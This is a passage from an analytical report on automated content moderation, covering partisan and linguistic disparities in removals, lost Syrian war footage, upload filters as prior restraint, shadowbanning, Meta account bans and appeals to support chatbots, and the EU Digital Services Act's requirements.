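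A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers or links. X, formerly Twitter, lets users write these notes on misleading posts and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Of the 19,569 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that met this standard, 70 percent were on posts by Republicans.

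Democrats posted more on X than Republicans did, so the volume of posts doesn't explain the difference. An excess of Democratic note-writers probably doesn't explain it either. Those writers could have skewed the proposed notes, 60 percent of which concerned Republicans. But requiring agreement between people with opposing views should have reduced that imbalance, and it grew instead. The notes cover only posts that somebody chose to check, which may not be typical of all misleading posts.

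Part of the difference may come from the quality of the news available to each side. In the tweets examined in *Friends as Sensors* (2026), most low-quality outlets leaned right, while nearly all links to left-leaning outlets went to highly rated ones. If people on both sides share whatever suits their party, those on the right will spread more misinformation without being any more careless.

### When does a gap show bias?

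Suppose a platform removes 60 of every 10,000 posts by group A and 210 of every 10,000 by group B. Group B may be breaking the rule more often, or the platform may be making more mistakes about it:

| Per 10,000 posts | Group A | Group B, with more violations | Group B, with more mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Violating posts removed | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Allowed posts removed | 10 | 10 | 160 |
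| All removals | 60 | 210 | 210 |

If group B breaks the rule more often, the platform is treating both groups alike. For each group, it catches half of the violations and wrongly removes about one in a thousand allowed posts. If the platform is instead making more mistakes on group B's posts, a member of group B who follows the rules is 16 times as likely to lose a post as a member of group A who does. The removal counts are 60 and 210 in both cases. The descriptions that Haimson and colleagues collected suggest that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules and transgender users mostly lost posts that didn't, but a survey of people who lost posts can't measure how often either group breaks the rules.

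To find out, researchers would need random samples of each group's posts, including those the platform left up. People would then have to judge the posts against the written rule, preferably without knowing each author's group. Reclaimed slurs, however, would be very hard to judge without that information. The platform would also have to disclose what first flagged each removed post and who decided to remove it.

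Even these data would test only how the rule is enforced. They wouldn't reveal bias in the rule itself, as in a blanket ban on a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed.

Platforms have made this question harder to study. Tech Policy Press' *What does research tell us about technology platform censorship*, a review of earlier studies, found little evidence that platforms single out conservatives. It also criticized Meta for shutting down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, and X for restricting access to its data and raising the price. For *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2022) observed communities on Twitch and Reddit, because outsiders can see little of the process behind a removal.

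Some comparisons take the content into account. Haimson and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that YouTube moderators removed more comments under right-leaning videos. Jiang's team attributed the difference to higher levels of misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. In a follow-up, the team found that comments were equally likely to be removed under left-leaning and right-leaning videos.

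Tech Against Terrorism, a partnership backed by the United Nations, alerted companies to almost 19,000 web addresses with terrorist content in 2021–22. According to The Century Foundation's *Social media war on terror unfairly censors Palestinians and Arabic speakers*, platforms removed 84 percent of the Islamist material and 61 percent of the far-right material. Experts had already judged all of it to be terrorist content, so the gap can't be due to one side breaking the rules more often. Automated detection can't explain it either, because the experts had found the material themselves. But the far-right items, only about 5 percent of the total, may have been on platforms that respond to fewer alerts, or come from groups that fewer companies had banned.

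### Syrian war footage

During the Syrian civil war, activists used YouTube to publish evidence of attacks that foreign journalists could not reach. By May 2019, at least 206,077 videos of rights violations had become unavailable on YouTube, according to Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues in a joint publication by EFF, the human rights group Witness and the Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage. Of these videos, 381 documented airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. YouTube had also closed thousands of Syrian channels, including those of established monitoring groups, after its software flagged them. In 2020 Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* reported a similar problem across Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Of 5,396 items that the organisation had cited in its reports since 2007, 619 (11 percent) were gone.

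The losses matter because courts use this material as evidence. In a Swedish case against a former Syrian rebel, judges used Facebook and Twitter posts to establish that only 41 hours had passed between the capture of seven soldiers and their execution.

A video may be missing because its owner deleted it or because it broke a reasonable rule, not because the platform made a mistake. Armed groups film their own crimes, and a video that celebrates a killing can break such a rule and still be valuable evidence. Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should quickly take down material that could incite violence, but wants them to preserve it for investigators.

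Restored videos are stronger evidence of error, because YouTube would have little reason to put back videos it still considered violations. By March 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped to restore more than 650,000 YouTube videos removed since 2017, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news organisation.

Software flagged many of the Syrian videos, but people may have made the final decision to remove them. YouTube said that until March 2020, people reviewed material its systems had flagged as terrorist or violent extremist before the company removed it. If so, reviewers approved many of the mistaken removals, perhaps because they, like the software, couldn't tell a witness's recording from propaganda.

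When its staff left their offices during the pandemic, YouTube announced that software would remove some videos without human review. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all warned that relying on software might cause wrongful removals (Taipei Times, 2020). If a video has been removed since then, outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone watched it first. Shared hash databases make mistakes even harder to trace. If one company wrongly labels a video as terrorist content and adds its hash to the database, filters at other companies can block copies of it too.

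### Arabic and Hebrew

In 2021 the press published internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. One of them put an error rate for Arabic posts about terrorism at 77 percent, but journalists have disagreed about whose errors these were. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) attributed them to human moderators, while *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* attributed them to algorithms and reported Facebook's reply that the figure was wrong. In 2026 EFF repeated the figure as the rate at which algorithms had deleted nonviolent Arabic posts.

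The figure probably means that 77 percent of the Arabic posts flagged as terrorist were harmless, a precision of 23 percent. It can't mean that Facebook deleted 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts, because hardly any Arabic would have been left on the site. Even a fairly selective system can have such low precision when violations are rare. Showing that Arabic speakers fared worse than others would also require equivalent figures from Facebook for other languages.

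In documents reported by Israel Hayom (2021), Facebook's staff wrote that they "were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic" and that this restricted political speech. They blamed part of the problem on relying too much on AI filters, but human reviewers also made mistakes. Most of those who handled Arabic were Moroccans, who struggled with many of the language's roughly 30 dialects and sometimes resorted to Google Translate.

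Facebook's rule on dangerous organisations and individuals made matters worse. It let the company remove posts that criticised, mocked or merely mentioned anyone on a list modelled on the US government's. Hamas was on the list, although it governed Gaza. Slaieh, a Gaza reporter who posted Hamas statements and photographs of wounded protesters, believed Facebook had banned him for doing his job. A classifier that applied this rule without error would still have flagged ordinary political reporting.

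In May 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza, Instagram briefly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem. The company apologised for confusing Islam's third-holiest site with a terrorist group, the Jersey Evening Post reported. Meta then commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine its conduct during the fighting. BSR's report, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), traced the block to a contractor's employee, who had taken the term from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. Software then applied the employee's mistake to all users.

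BSR could use Meta's internal data, which makes its findings stronger than counts made from outside. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had missed more violations in Hebrew. The gap came partly from Meta's choice of which languages to build software for. At the time, it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR found no intentional bias, but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

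EFF says that researchers in the region still report excessive removals five years after the Haugen documents, and that users' ways of getting a remedy "have all but collapsed". EFF doesn't give a new error rate to compare with the old one.

### Languages with little training data

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, has studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. EFF describes the series as evidence of persistent inequities. Few labelled examples exist in any of these languages, and the centre found inconsistent, biased and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. It blamed companies for hiring too few people who speak the languages, and noted that the languages keep changing.

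Bad labels probably cause errors, but they don't show how many posts speakers of these languages lose, or whether they lose more than English speakers do. Only the companies have the removal records that could show this.

Posts in poorly served languages can also be moderated too little. According to MPR News, Facebook could not flag words in Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, so its engineers struggled to detect reports of employers abusing Filipino domestic workers in the Middle East. This fits the classifier tests, in which speakers of the worst-served languages mainly lost protection from abuse.

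### Women's posts

Golunova (2025), in *A Misogynistic Glitch?*, argues that automated moderation fails women by removing their lawful posts and by missing abuse directed at them. In one of her examples, Facebook suspended the Australian feminist Clementine Ford's account several times after she exposed sexist threats or fought back against trolls, but its software did not remove the original messages. In another, Meta removed posts condemning violence against women after an algorithm flagged them as hate speech. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, overruled the company.

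In the Oversight Board case, software found the posts, but the rule was partly responsible for their removal. A hate speech policy that protects men and women in the same way can lead to the removal of angry generalisations about men, even when the writer is describing male violence. Companies have argued over the phrase "men are scum" since at least 2017. Golunova blames missed abuse on vague definitions of misogyny, which let offensive posts pass as humour, and on software that fails to recognise coded language. The cause of Ford's suspensions is less clear. Hostile users may have reported her, and a person or a program may have acted on the reports.

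These cases show that the failures happen, but Golunova's article, a legal and theoretical critique, doesn't measure how often they happen to women compared with men. In the survey by Haimson and colleagues, women's odds of losing a post were 1.2 times those of men, and their odds of losing an account were 1.1 times those of men, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Women may therefore lose different posts from men without losing noticeably more of them. The survey also didn't cover abuse that platforms had left up, which may be the larger part of the problem.

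### After Meta's rule changes in January 2025

Meta's looser rules and narrower automated searches should reduce wrongful removals, and the company reported that mistakes in the United States had halved. But it gave one figure for all users, which doesn't show whether transgender, Black or conservative users benefited most. The gap between groups could have shrunk, stayed the same or grown in relative terms.

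A group can also be treated worse even when fewer of its posts are removed. Meta's new rules allow some insults against transgender people that the old rules banned, so Meta now leaves up more abuse aimed at them. A transgender user might have fewer posts removed than before and still leave the site because of abusive replies. To judge the effect of the changes, researchers would have to measure both wrongful removals and exposure to abuse for each group, before and after January 2025.

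Mark Zuckerberg argued that fact-checkers were biased against Republicans, and Meta replaced them in the United States with a system of user-written notes like X's. Renault and colleagues expect Republicans to keep receiving more sanctions than Democrats under this system, as they did on X, so the change may not have the political effect its supporters expected.

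## What control do users lose when software decides?

Users had little control over moderation even when people did most of it. Platforms kept their detailed rules secret, gave few reasons for their decisions and often ignored complaints. Automation has made some of these problems worse. Software can block a post before anyone reads it, or show it to fewer people without telling the author. One fault can ban thousands of users, and those who ask for help may reach only a chatbot.

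User agency means a user's ability to foresee, understand, influence, contest or avoid a moderation decision. A user with agency can learn the rule and predict how the platform will apply it. After a decision, they can find out what happened and why, and get a hearing. If still dissatisfied, they can leave the platform with their contacts and archive.

### Knowing the rule and predicting the result

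Platforms used to enforce internal rules that differed from the ones they published. *Raging Against the Machine* (West, 2017) describes internal guidelines that specified exactly how much blood or bare skin human reviewers should allow. The public saw these guidelines only through leaks until Facebook published a lightly redacted version in 2018.

Automation adds a gap between the written rule and what the software does. Someone who has read the whole policy on threats still can't predict that a classifier will score a joke about a film review at 0.72, or know which scores lead to removal. Giving the written policy to a language model may narrow this gap, because users can then read the instructions the model is given, if the company publishes them.

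Human reviewers were hard to predict too, since they worked fast, saw little context and came from different cultures. Following the rules doesn't protect users from mistaken removals, which remained common when people and software shared the work. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two of every ten removals the company made in December 2024 may have been mistakes, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026).

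A bug in the safety systems of the chat service Discord wrongly banned accounts from May 2026 onwards and may have affected around 8,200, as Washenko (2026) reported in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*. Users could not have foreseen this, and a user who saw only their own ban could not tell whether a bug or something they had written had caused it. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they are unlikely to make the same one thousands of times. However, once a company finds a bug, it can look for every account the bug affected, whereas it would have to track down reviewers' mistakes one by one.

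### Blocking a post before anyone reads it

In *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, Llansó (2020) argues that upload filters, which screen posts before publication, could take control away from users even if they were perfectly accurate. Prior restraint is the legal term for stopping speech in advance instead of penalising it afterwards. Governments practised it after the invention of printing, when they required a licence for each book.

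Normally people speak first and others judge what they said. An upload filter reverses this order by checking each post before it appears. A better classifier will wrongly block fewer posts, but users still can't publish anything until it passes the filter.

If a user jokingly tells a friend "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" and the comment appears at once, the friend may joke back, and a reviewer who later checks the exchange will see that nobody felt threatened. If a filter blocks the comment at upload, the friend never learns that it existed, so the reviewer has no reply to consider and the friend can't vouch for it.

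Vargas Penagos (2025), in *The digital prior restraint*, compares upload filters with older kinds of prior restraint and finds several of the same problems:

- **Delay.** Filters usually work instantly, but a wrongly blocked post has to wait for an appeal, and some systems hold suspicious posts until a person has checked them. News can lose most of its value in a short time.
- **The burden of acting.** The author has to challenge the decision, often without knowing which arguments would help.
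- **Judgment in the abstract.** The filter has to guess what a post would do, because it hasn't yet had any effect.

In the last quarter of 2024, Meta restored 1.39 million pieces of content that it had penalised on Facebook under its rule on nudity and sexual activity. It restored about 93 percent of them only after the user appealed. These figures include posts that Meta acted on after publication, so the burden of appealing isn't limited to upload filters.

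American law treats prior restraint with great suspicion, while the European Court of Human Rights allows it but requires "the most careful scrutiny". Both positions grew out of cases against governments, so they apply most directly when a state orders platforms to filter. According to Open Rights Group's *Legal Advice on Prior Restraint Provisions in the Online Safety Bill*, the British government's bill would have done this. The comparison with state censorship is weaker when a company filters by choice, because the author can publish somewhere else. But Vargas Penagos points out that European states also have a duty to protect free expression from private interference.

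Llansó is right that accuracy can't restore the order in which speech comes before judgment, but it may matter more that readers have time to see a post, respond to it and defend it. If software let every post appear and deleted the bad ones two seconds later, judgment would follow speech, but almost nobody would have read the deleted posts, and the people who wrote them would be hardly better off. If a filter had blocked every copy of *The Terror of War* at upload, Norwegians would have found it much harder to challenge Facebook's rule.

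The objection also applies to people who approve posts in advance, such as the moderator of a small forum. Software matters because only software can screen everything on a large platform. The objection is weakest for hash matching, where people have already judged the material. Few people would want each copy of the Christchurch video to be seen before Facebook could remove it. The objection is strongest for new posts that a classifier blocks without anyone reading them.

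### Finding out what happened and why

The most detailed evidence about explanations comes from 380 people who had lost posts or accounts, mostly on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. They sent reports to Onlinecensorship.org, an advocacy website, between November 2015 and August 2017. Suzor, West and colleagues (2019), in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, read all of the reports and counted the main complaints:

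| What users reported | Reports | Share of 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure which content had led to the decision | 108 | 28% |
| Confident that they understood the decision | 190 | 50% |
| Explained the decision with their own theory of the platform's motives | 214 | 56% |
| Suspected political motives | 96 | 25% |
| Believed that software had moderated their content | 50 | 13% |
| Suspected a hidden restriction or an undisclosed penalty | 17 | 4% |

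The second and third rows add up to 404, so at least 24 people were both confident that they understood a decision and explained it with a theory of their own, which may have been wrong.

The Australian owner of a Facebook page with many contributors reported that Facebook took down the whole page because of a single "malicious or misleading" post, but didn't identify the post. The owner guessed that it concerned either authoritarianism in American politics or a Chinese plan for a global power grid. When the owner offered to delete the post, Facebook replied that it had a no-tolerance policy and still didn't say which post it was.

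These percentages don't describe moderated users in general, because people chose to report their cases and those who felt badly treated were more likely to do so. Two of the researchers had also helped to develop the website. Some respondents had clearly broken a rule, including one who was puzzled that Facebook had banned him for calling rape "a natural instinct". A representative sample would probably show less confusion. But the Australian case alone is enough to show that Facebook could take down a page without identifying the post responsible.

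The reports also provide little evidence about automation, because most of them predate the platforms' main shift to machine learning. Users couldn't see how a platform had reached its decision, so even the 50 who blamed software were guessing. The survey is better evidence that explanations were poor under human moderation than that software made them worse.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a post's removal, rather than relying on users to report removals to a campaign. Volunteers run most Reddit communities, often with the help of simple software. Only 18 percent of users agreed that the removal was appropriate. This suggests that having a human moderator doesn't guarantee that users will accept a decision, though the figure doesn't show whether they understood it.

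Automated decisions are harder to explain because a classifier produces only a score, whereas a reviewer can describe what was wrong with a post. In comments to an American trade body, the Center for Democracy and Technology noted of automated filters in general that companies often find it difficult or impossible to explain why a tool flagged something (CDT, 2021).

A company that uses moderation software can still tell a user which post and which rule are at issue. Suzor and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to including a link or an extract in each notice. They also want platforms to disclose whether software, another user or a government first flagged the post. With that information, a user could correct a misunderstanding or avoid repeating a mistake, even without knowing how the classifier calculated its score. EFF reports that platforms still haven't fully adopted many of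 the safeguards campaigners have asked for.

### Reduced reach without notice

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people without telling the user who posted it. Users call this shadowbanning. Because the user isn't notified, they don't learn the platform's reason and can't appeal the decision.

There is a reasonable case for shadowbanning spammers, which means hiding their posts without telling them, because a spammer who learns that an account is blocked opens another one. Meta obtained a patent in 2015 for a system that could hide a comment from everyone except the person who wrote it, according to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*. The patent shows that Meta had considered the technique, but not how often it has used it. The article also describes a French study of more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles, which found that nearly one in 40 had been shadowbanned.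 At that rate, about 60,000 of the profiles were affected.

People can hide posts as easily as software can. Automation's contribution is scale, since no staff could adjust the reach of every borderline post.

Users can't easily tell a hidden restriction from an ordinary loss of interest. Tech Policy Press' *Pro-Abortion, Anti-Abortion Activists Have One Thing in Common* reports that anti-abortion activists often treat a sudden fall in engagement as confirmation that a platform has acted against them. Their opponents are suspicious of the platforms too. But engagement could also fall because readers were bored, a rival topic was in the news, or the platform had changed its recommendations for everyone.

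Surveys, too, can show how suspicion of censorship affects users, but only the companies' records could show how often it is correct. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed 627 British TikTok users and found that marginalised users often felt censored for content that broke no rule. In research described in the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning*, many users who believed a platform had shadowbanned them felt frustrated, saw less engagement and thought worse of the platform.

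### Home-made theories and changed words

Users who get no reliable explanation for moderation decisions form their own theories. Different people who wrote to Onlinecensorship.org believed that platforms were biased against conservatives, supporters of Bernie Sanders, vegans and opponents of vaccination. One blamed young staff with left-wing ideas about identity, while another blamed male moderators who disliked feminists. Facebook had enough reviewers that it could have employed both kinds, but neither user could check. A user whom Twitter had suspended for discussing Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about senior Democrats and child trafficking, took the suspension as proof of a cover-up.

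Some users test their theories about moderation. The owner of an organic farm shop suspected Twitter of hiding posts about genetically modified food and Hillary Clinton. The owner compared the account's posts in two browsers, one of which disguised the viewer's location, and found differences. Suzor and colleagues couldn't verify the claim, but thought that if it was true, Twitter had most likely withheld the posts in certain countries.

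Many others replace words they think are risky. On TikTok and elsewhere, people write "unalive" for "kill" or "seggs" for "sex" because they believe the ordinary word will lose them viewers or get their video removed. These substitutes could get past a list of banned words, but a language model can often infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. Users rarely find out whether the substitute made a difference. If a video about suicide prevention stays up, its maker may credit the word "unalive", although the platform might never have objected to "suicide". People can therefore hold a mistaken belief for years and avoid speaking plainly about serious subjects because of it.

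Creators, who earn money or a reputation from their posts, have the most reason to adapt. *Algorithmic agency and “fighting back” against discriminatory Instagram content moderation* (Willcox, 2025) describes influencers who open back-up accounts in case Instagram restricts the first one, and who learn to play what they call "the algorithm game" to stay visible. Cobbe predicted that users would edit themselves to suit a company's idea of acceptable speech. These creators do something similar, though they often have to guess what the company will accept.

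Willcox's main example is Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black, plus-sized British model. Instagram almost immediately removed a portrait of her under its rule on exposed breasts. She and two colleagues asked their followers to post the same picture, and recorded about 1,000 removals. They also collected photographs of thin white women in similar poses that Instagram had left up.

The campaign shows that Instagram kept removing one disputed photograph. It doesn't show how many copies survived, or whether software or reviewers removed the others. Either hash matching or many reviewers applying the same rule could have produced this pattern. A chosen set of surviving photographs also doesn't measure the difference between groups. Willcox studied the campaign's public posts and didn't interview Nicholas-Williams, so the article gives better evidence of what the removals came to mean than of what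 caused them.

### Getting a hearing

In 2007 Kelli Roman noticed that Facebook had deleted a photograph of her breastfeeding her daughter. She wrote to ask why, got no reply and started a protest group. In December 2008 more than 11,000 users changed their profile pictures to an image of a nursing mother, and over 82,000 signed a petition. Facebook kept its rule, and a spokesman said the photographs it acted on were "almost exclusively" ones that other users had complained about. Long before software made these decisions, users could already lose a photograph and get no reply when they asked why.

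West followed this campaign through nearly a decade of protests, which only partly changed the policy. Individual users were more likely to get their content back if they already had an audience, or contacts in the press or advocacy groups. West chose the case because it was prominent and well documented, so the case can't show how often obscure users succeed. But the same pattern appeared in 2026, after Meta had put AI in charge of more of its decisions and customer support.

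Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. One night in March, Meta notified her that it had marked the accounts for deletion because of fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. Her husband compared it to someone closing down their shop. Meta restored the accounts and apologised for its mistake after the *New York Times* asked about them.

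The newspaper asked Meta about five banned accounts. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the company's answer. Meta said it had banned two accounts by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, and Meta maintained that those bans were correct because the hackers had broken its child safety rules. It restored both accounts anyway.

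One of these belonged to Athenia Rodney, who runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In 2025 Meta accused her of sharing material that exploited children. Meta told her that its technology had detected a violation and acted on it. She searched the group's photographs for whatever had triggered the accusation and found nothing. Then she remembered that Meta had recently warned her about logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta. She sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta's staff on LinkedIn, without success.

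Rodney's case shows why users need a hearing even when detection is accurate. If Meta is right, its software correctly detected a serious violation, but the ban punished the victim of a crime. The missing fact was who had been using the account. Rodney had evidence about that and needed someone who could consider it.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older moderation tools had banned all five accounts and that its new ones make fewer mistakes than people do. The five cases therefore can't show how well the new tools work. But 凤凰网科技 describes the older tools as AI too, so the reply doesn't defend automated moderation in general. It also addresses only the original bans, not why Hanson's appeal failed. Constantin reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

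Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts on 24 September 2026. SmarterArticles, which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News, says she stayed up for about 26 hours trying to get them back. Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. It told her that her Facebook account didn't follow its rules, but not which rule. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta's subscription service because she expected it to include human support. Instead, she reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had used up her "support interactions".

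Ault found a record of strange login attempts and suspects that someone tried to hack her account, but nobody outside Meta knows why it banned her. The company didn't answer The Canadian Press's questions directly and referred the agency to a blog post that mentioned its AI support assistant. Her ban therefore isn't a proven mistake, but her case shows that a user could go through every channel Meta offered, and even pay for one, without learning what Meta thought she had done.

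News reports favor dramatic cases, so they can't show what share of banned users reach a person. Human support didn't always engage with users' arguments either. Facebook's support staff gave the Australian page owner no useful answer years earlier. *Defaulting to Boilerplate Answers, they Didn’t Engage in a Genuine Conversation* (Ma and Kou, 2023), a study of YouTubers, has a similar complaint in its title. Automation removes the chance of finding a sympathetic employee who will take a second look. Hanson and Rodney got a second look only when a journalist asked on their behalf.

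### Leaving with contacts and an archive

People who dislike a platform's decisions can in theory leave. They can do so on reasonable terms if they have time to download their photographs and tell their friends where to find them, but a sudden ban doesn't give them that time.

Ault's Facebook profile was 20 years old and one of her Instagram accounts dated from 2011. She works in marketing and communications, and prospective clients could no longer see her portfolio. Friends might think she had blocked them, and she had no way to explain. Rodney opened new accounts, but sponsors who saw only 500 followers doubted that her organisation had existed for 17 years.

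Companies could disable accounts long before AI, and a ban by a human reviewer locks a user out just as completely. But automated systems can disable far more accounts in a day, which makes it more serious that banned users can't retrieve their data or tell followers where to find them. Whether a person or software made the decision, a platform could give banned users a few weeks to download their archive and could show their followers a forwarding address. It would need exceptions for fraud and child abuse material. Hanson and Rodney faced those accusations, so users like them would still need a way to clear their names first.

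Creators can't move their followers to another platform as easily as their photographs, because the followers' accounts are with the original platform. Even creators who choose to leave lose most of their followers, who don't move with them. Back-up accounts on the same platform offer little protection, since Meta banned all six accounts that Rodney used.

### Abuse also takes control away

Less moderation wouldn't necessarily give users more control. People who face threats whenever they post may stop posting, even if no platform rule stops them. One woman told Onlinecensorship.org that Facebook had suspended her five times for fairly harmless posts, such as one about suicide rates among women and men. She said it had also left up hundreds of posts she had reported, including some that called for the mass rape of women. She couldn't predict what Facebook would do about her own posts or get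 it to act on other people's.

Both using upload filters and doing without them can be faulted for the work they leave to users. An author whose post is wrongly blocked has to complain, while without a filter the target of abuse has to find, read and report each message. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of this point when it held Delfi, an Estonian news site, liable for hateful comments that had stayed up for six weeks. The majority reasoned that a large commercial site is better placed than the victims to remove such comments quickly. Two dissenting judges warned that the duty would push websites into constant monitoring and a blanket form of prior restraint. Vargas Penagos also cites the court's view that states must let people take part in public debate without fear.

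For many users, a filter that stops a flood of threats makes it possible to speak at all. This is a good argument for automated detection, and sometimes for blocking posts before anyone sees them. It also means that critics can't count every blocked post as a loss of control.

It doesn't excuse most of what happened to Hanson, Rodney and Ault. Meta could have told each of them exactly what it accused them of, and let them answer, without exposing anyone to more abuse. Hidden restrictions on spammers and persistent harassers are harder to give up, because they would know from a notice when to open a new account.

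## Do appeals give users a real say?

Some users get their posts or accounts back by appealing, but appeals rarely give anyone a say in the rule, software or threshold behind the decision. Users can't even be sure of a new review of their own case, because the platform may send an appeal to the same software that made the original decision. European law now gives users several safeguards, including the right to take a dispute to an outside body, but it may not guarantee that a person reads each complaint.

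### An appeal that cannot succeed

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested whether the chance to appeal improves people's opinion of automated moderation. In a large online experiment, participants considered a decision that had gone against them. Some could appeal in one of several ways, while a comparison group could not. The researchers measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision, and how much control they felt they had. To the researchers' surprise, none of the appeal designs did better on these measures than having no appeal.

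However, the experiment's cases were hypothetical, and nothing participants wrote could change the result. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points this out and cites earlier evidence that people's satisfaction with a moderation process depends partly on whether they win. The experiment therefore compared a losing appeal with no appeal. It suggests that people get little comfort from being heard and then refused, but it can't show how they would feel about an appeal that restored their post.

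Users' feelings are also an imperfect guide to how much control they have. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) describes other experiments in which settings for controlling a social media feed made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. A company could apparently please its users with settings that do nothing, while a fair appeals process might leave people who lose their appeals as unhappy as before. It is better to judge whether users have a real say by what their appeals can change.

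In the 2020 experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues found that participants used their appeals to question not only the decision but also the purpose of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. Many asked for a person to review the case. The person who posted the joking threat about the film could object that the comment was a joke, that Facebook has no business policing jokes between friends, that software shouldn't judge them, and that much nastier comments are still up. A reviewer who can only restore the comment or leave it down can consider whether it was a joke, but can't do much about the other complaints.

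### What users would ask for

Facebook once required people to use their real names, and its software kept suspending Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Lance Brown Eyes appealed and got his name back. Many others appealed, but Facebook didn't change the software until the community took the story to the press. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) use this case to distinguish an appeal from what they call contestability, which would let users influence how the system makes decisions.

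In June 2020 the team asked 33 people to design such a system in nine online workshops. Three were for people of colour, three for LGBTQ+ people and three for artists, because platforms had wrongly removed many posts from all three groups. About two thirds of the participants had experienced moderation or had a friend who had.

Participants began by grading a social network as if they were its teacher, choosing the subjects themselves. Twenty graded it on inclusiveness or something similar, and almost as many, 19, graded it on competence, which included being accurate, reliable and useful. Fourteen chose communication and ten chose equality or fairness.

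Participants then considered four ways of challenging a decision: the usual "request review" button, a form that lists what reviewers take into account, a community forum, and a professional agent who argues the user's case. When they designed their own systems, many wanted representation. One suggested asking 1,000 randomly chosen Facebook users whether the site should allow a post. Others preferred an elected board that would help set the standards and hear disputes. Some ideas concerned communication, such as help with putting an argument together or a video call with the moderator. One participant imagined a magic mug into which users would pour their worries, which would evaporate and reappear in the mugs of Instagram's directors. The directors would then have to discuss them at their next meeting.

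The participants saw problems with their own proposals. Majorities can be wrong about minorities, extremists may be the most eager to volunteer, and randomly chosen jurors may not turn up. Jurors would also have to look at distressing material. Participants couldn't agree on whether people outside a community should judge its speech at all.

With so few participants, all of them volunteers, the workshops can't show what most users want. Participants also discussed only examples of removed posts or suspended accounts. A workshop about threats that a platform had ignored might have produced quite different designs.

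### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, legally requires platforms to meet some of these wishes. Suppose Facebook removes the film comment and its author lives in France.

When Facebook removes a comment, Article 17 requires it to send the commenter a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule that the comment broke, and how to challenge the removal. It must also disclose whether software found the comment or helped decide what to do with it. The same duty applies when a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, so secretly reducing an ordinary user's reach would normally break the law. The article exempts deceptive commercial material posted in large volumes, so platforms don't have to notify many of the spammers whom a notice would help.

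Article 20 gives a post's author at least six months to complain to Facebook, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and Facebook may not make them by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if Facebook leaves it up, so the right also helps the targets of abuse, whom the workshops largely left out.

If Facebook refuses to restore the comment, the author can go to court or, under Article 21, to an outside dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms. The user pays nothing or a small fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes. That may be soon enough for a film joke, but a business that loses its account for three months could lose most of its customers. The platform must take part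 in good faith, but it doesn't have to obey the decision.

Article 15 requires platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. They must state how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, and give indicators of their software's accuracy and possible error rate. But the article doesn't define an error, so a reported error rate may depend heavily on how the company measured it.

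Online platforms other than small businesses must also send their statements of reasons to the European Commission, which publishes them in a database. Each entry records whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. Researchers need this information to explain why one group loses more posts than another. But the companies report on their own decisions, and the database doesn't include the posts. A researcher could count the threats that Facebook reports removing by software, but couldn't find the film comment among them and see that it was a joke. Researchers also can't use the database to tell which groups lost the most posts, because it doesn't identify who wrote the posts.

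### Meta's account bans

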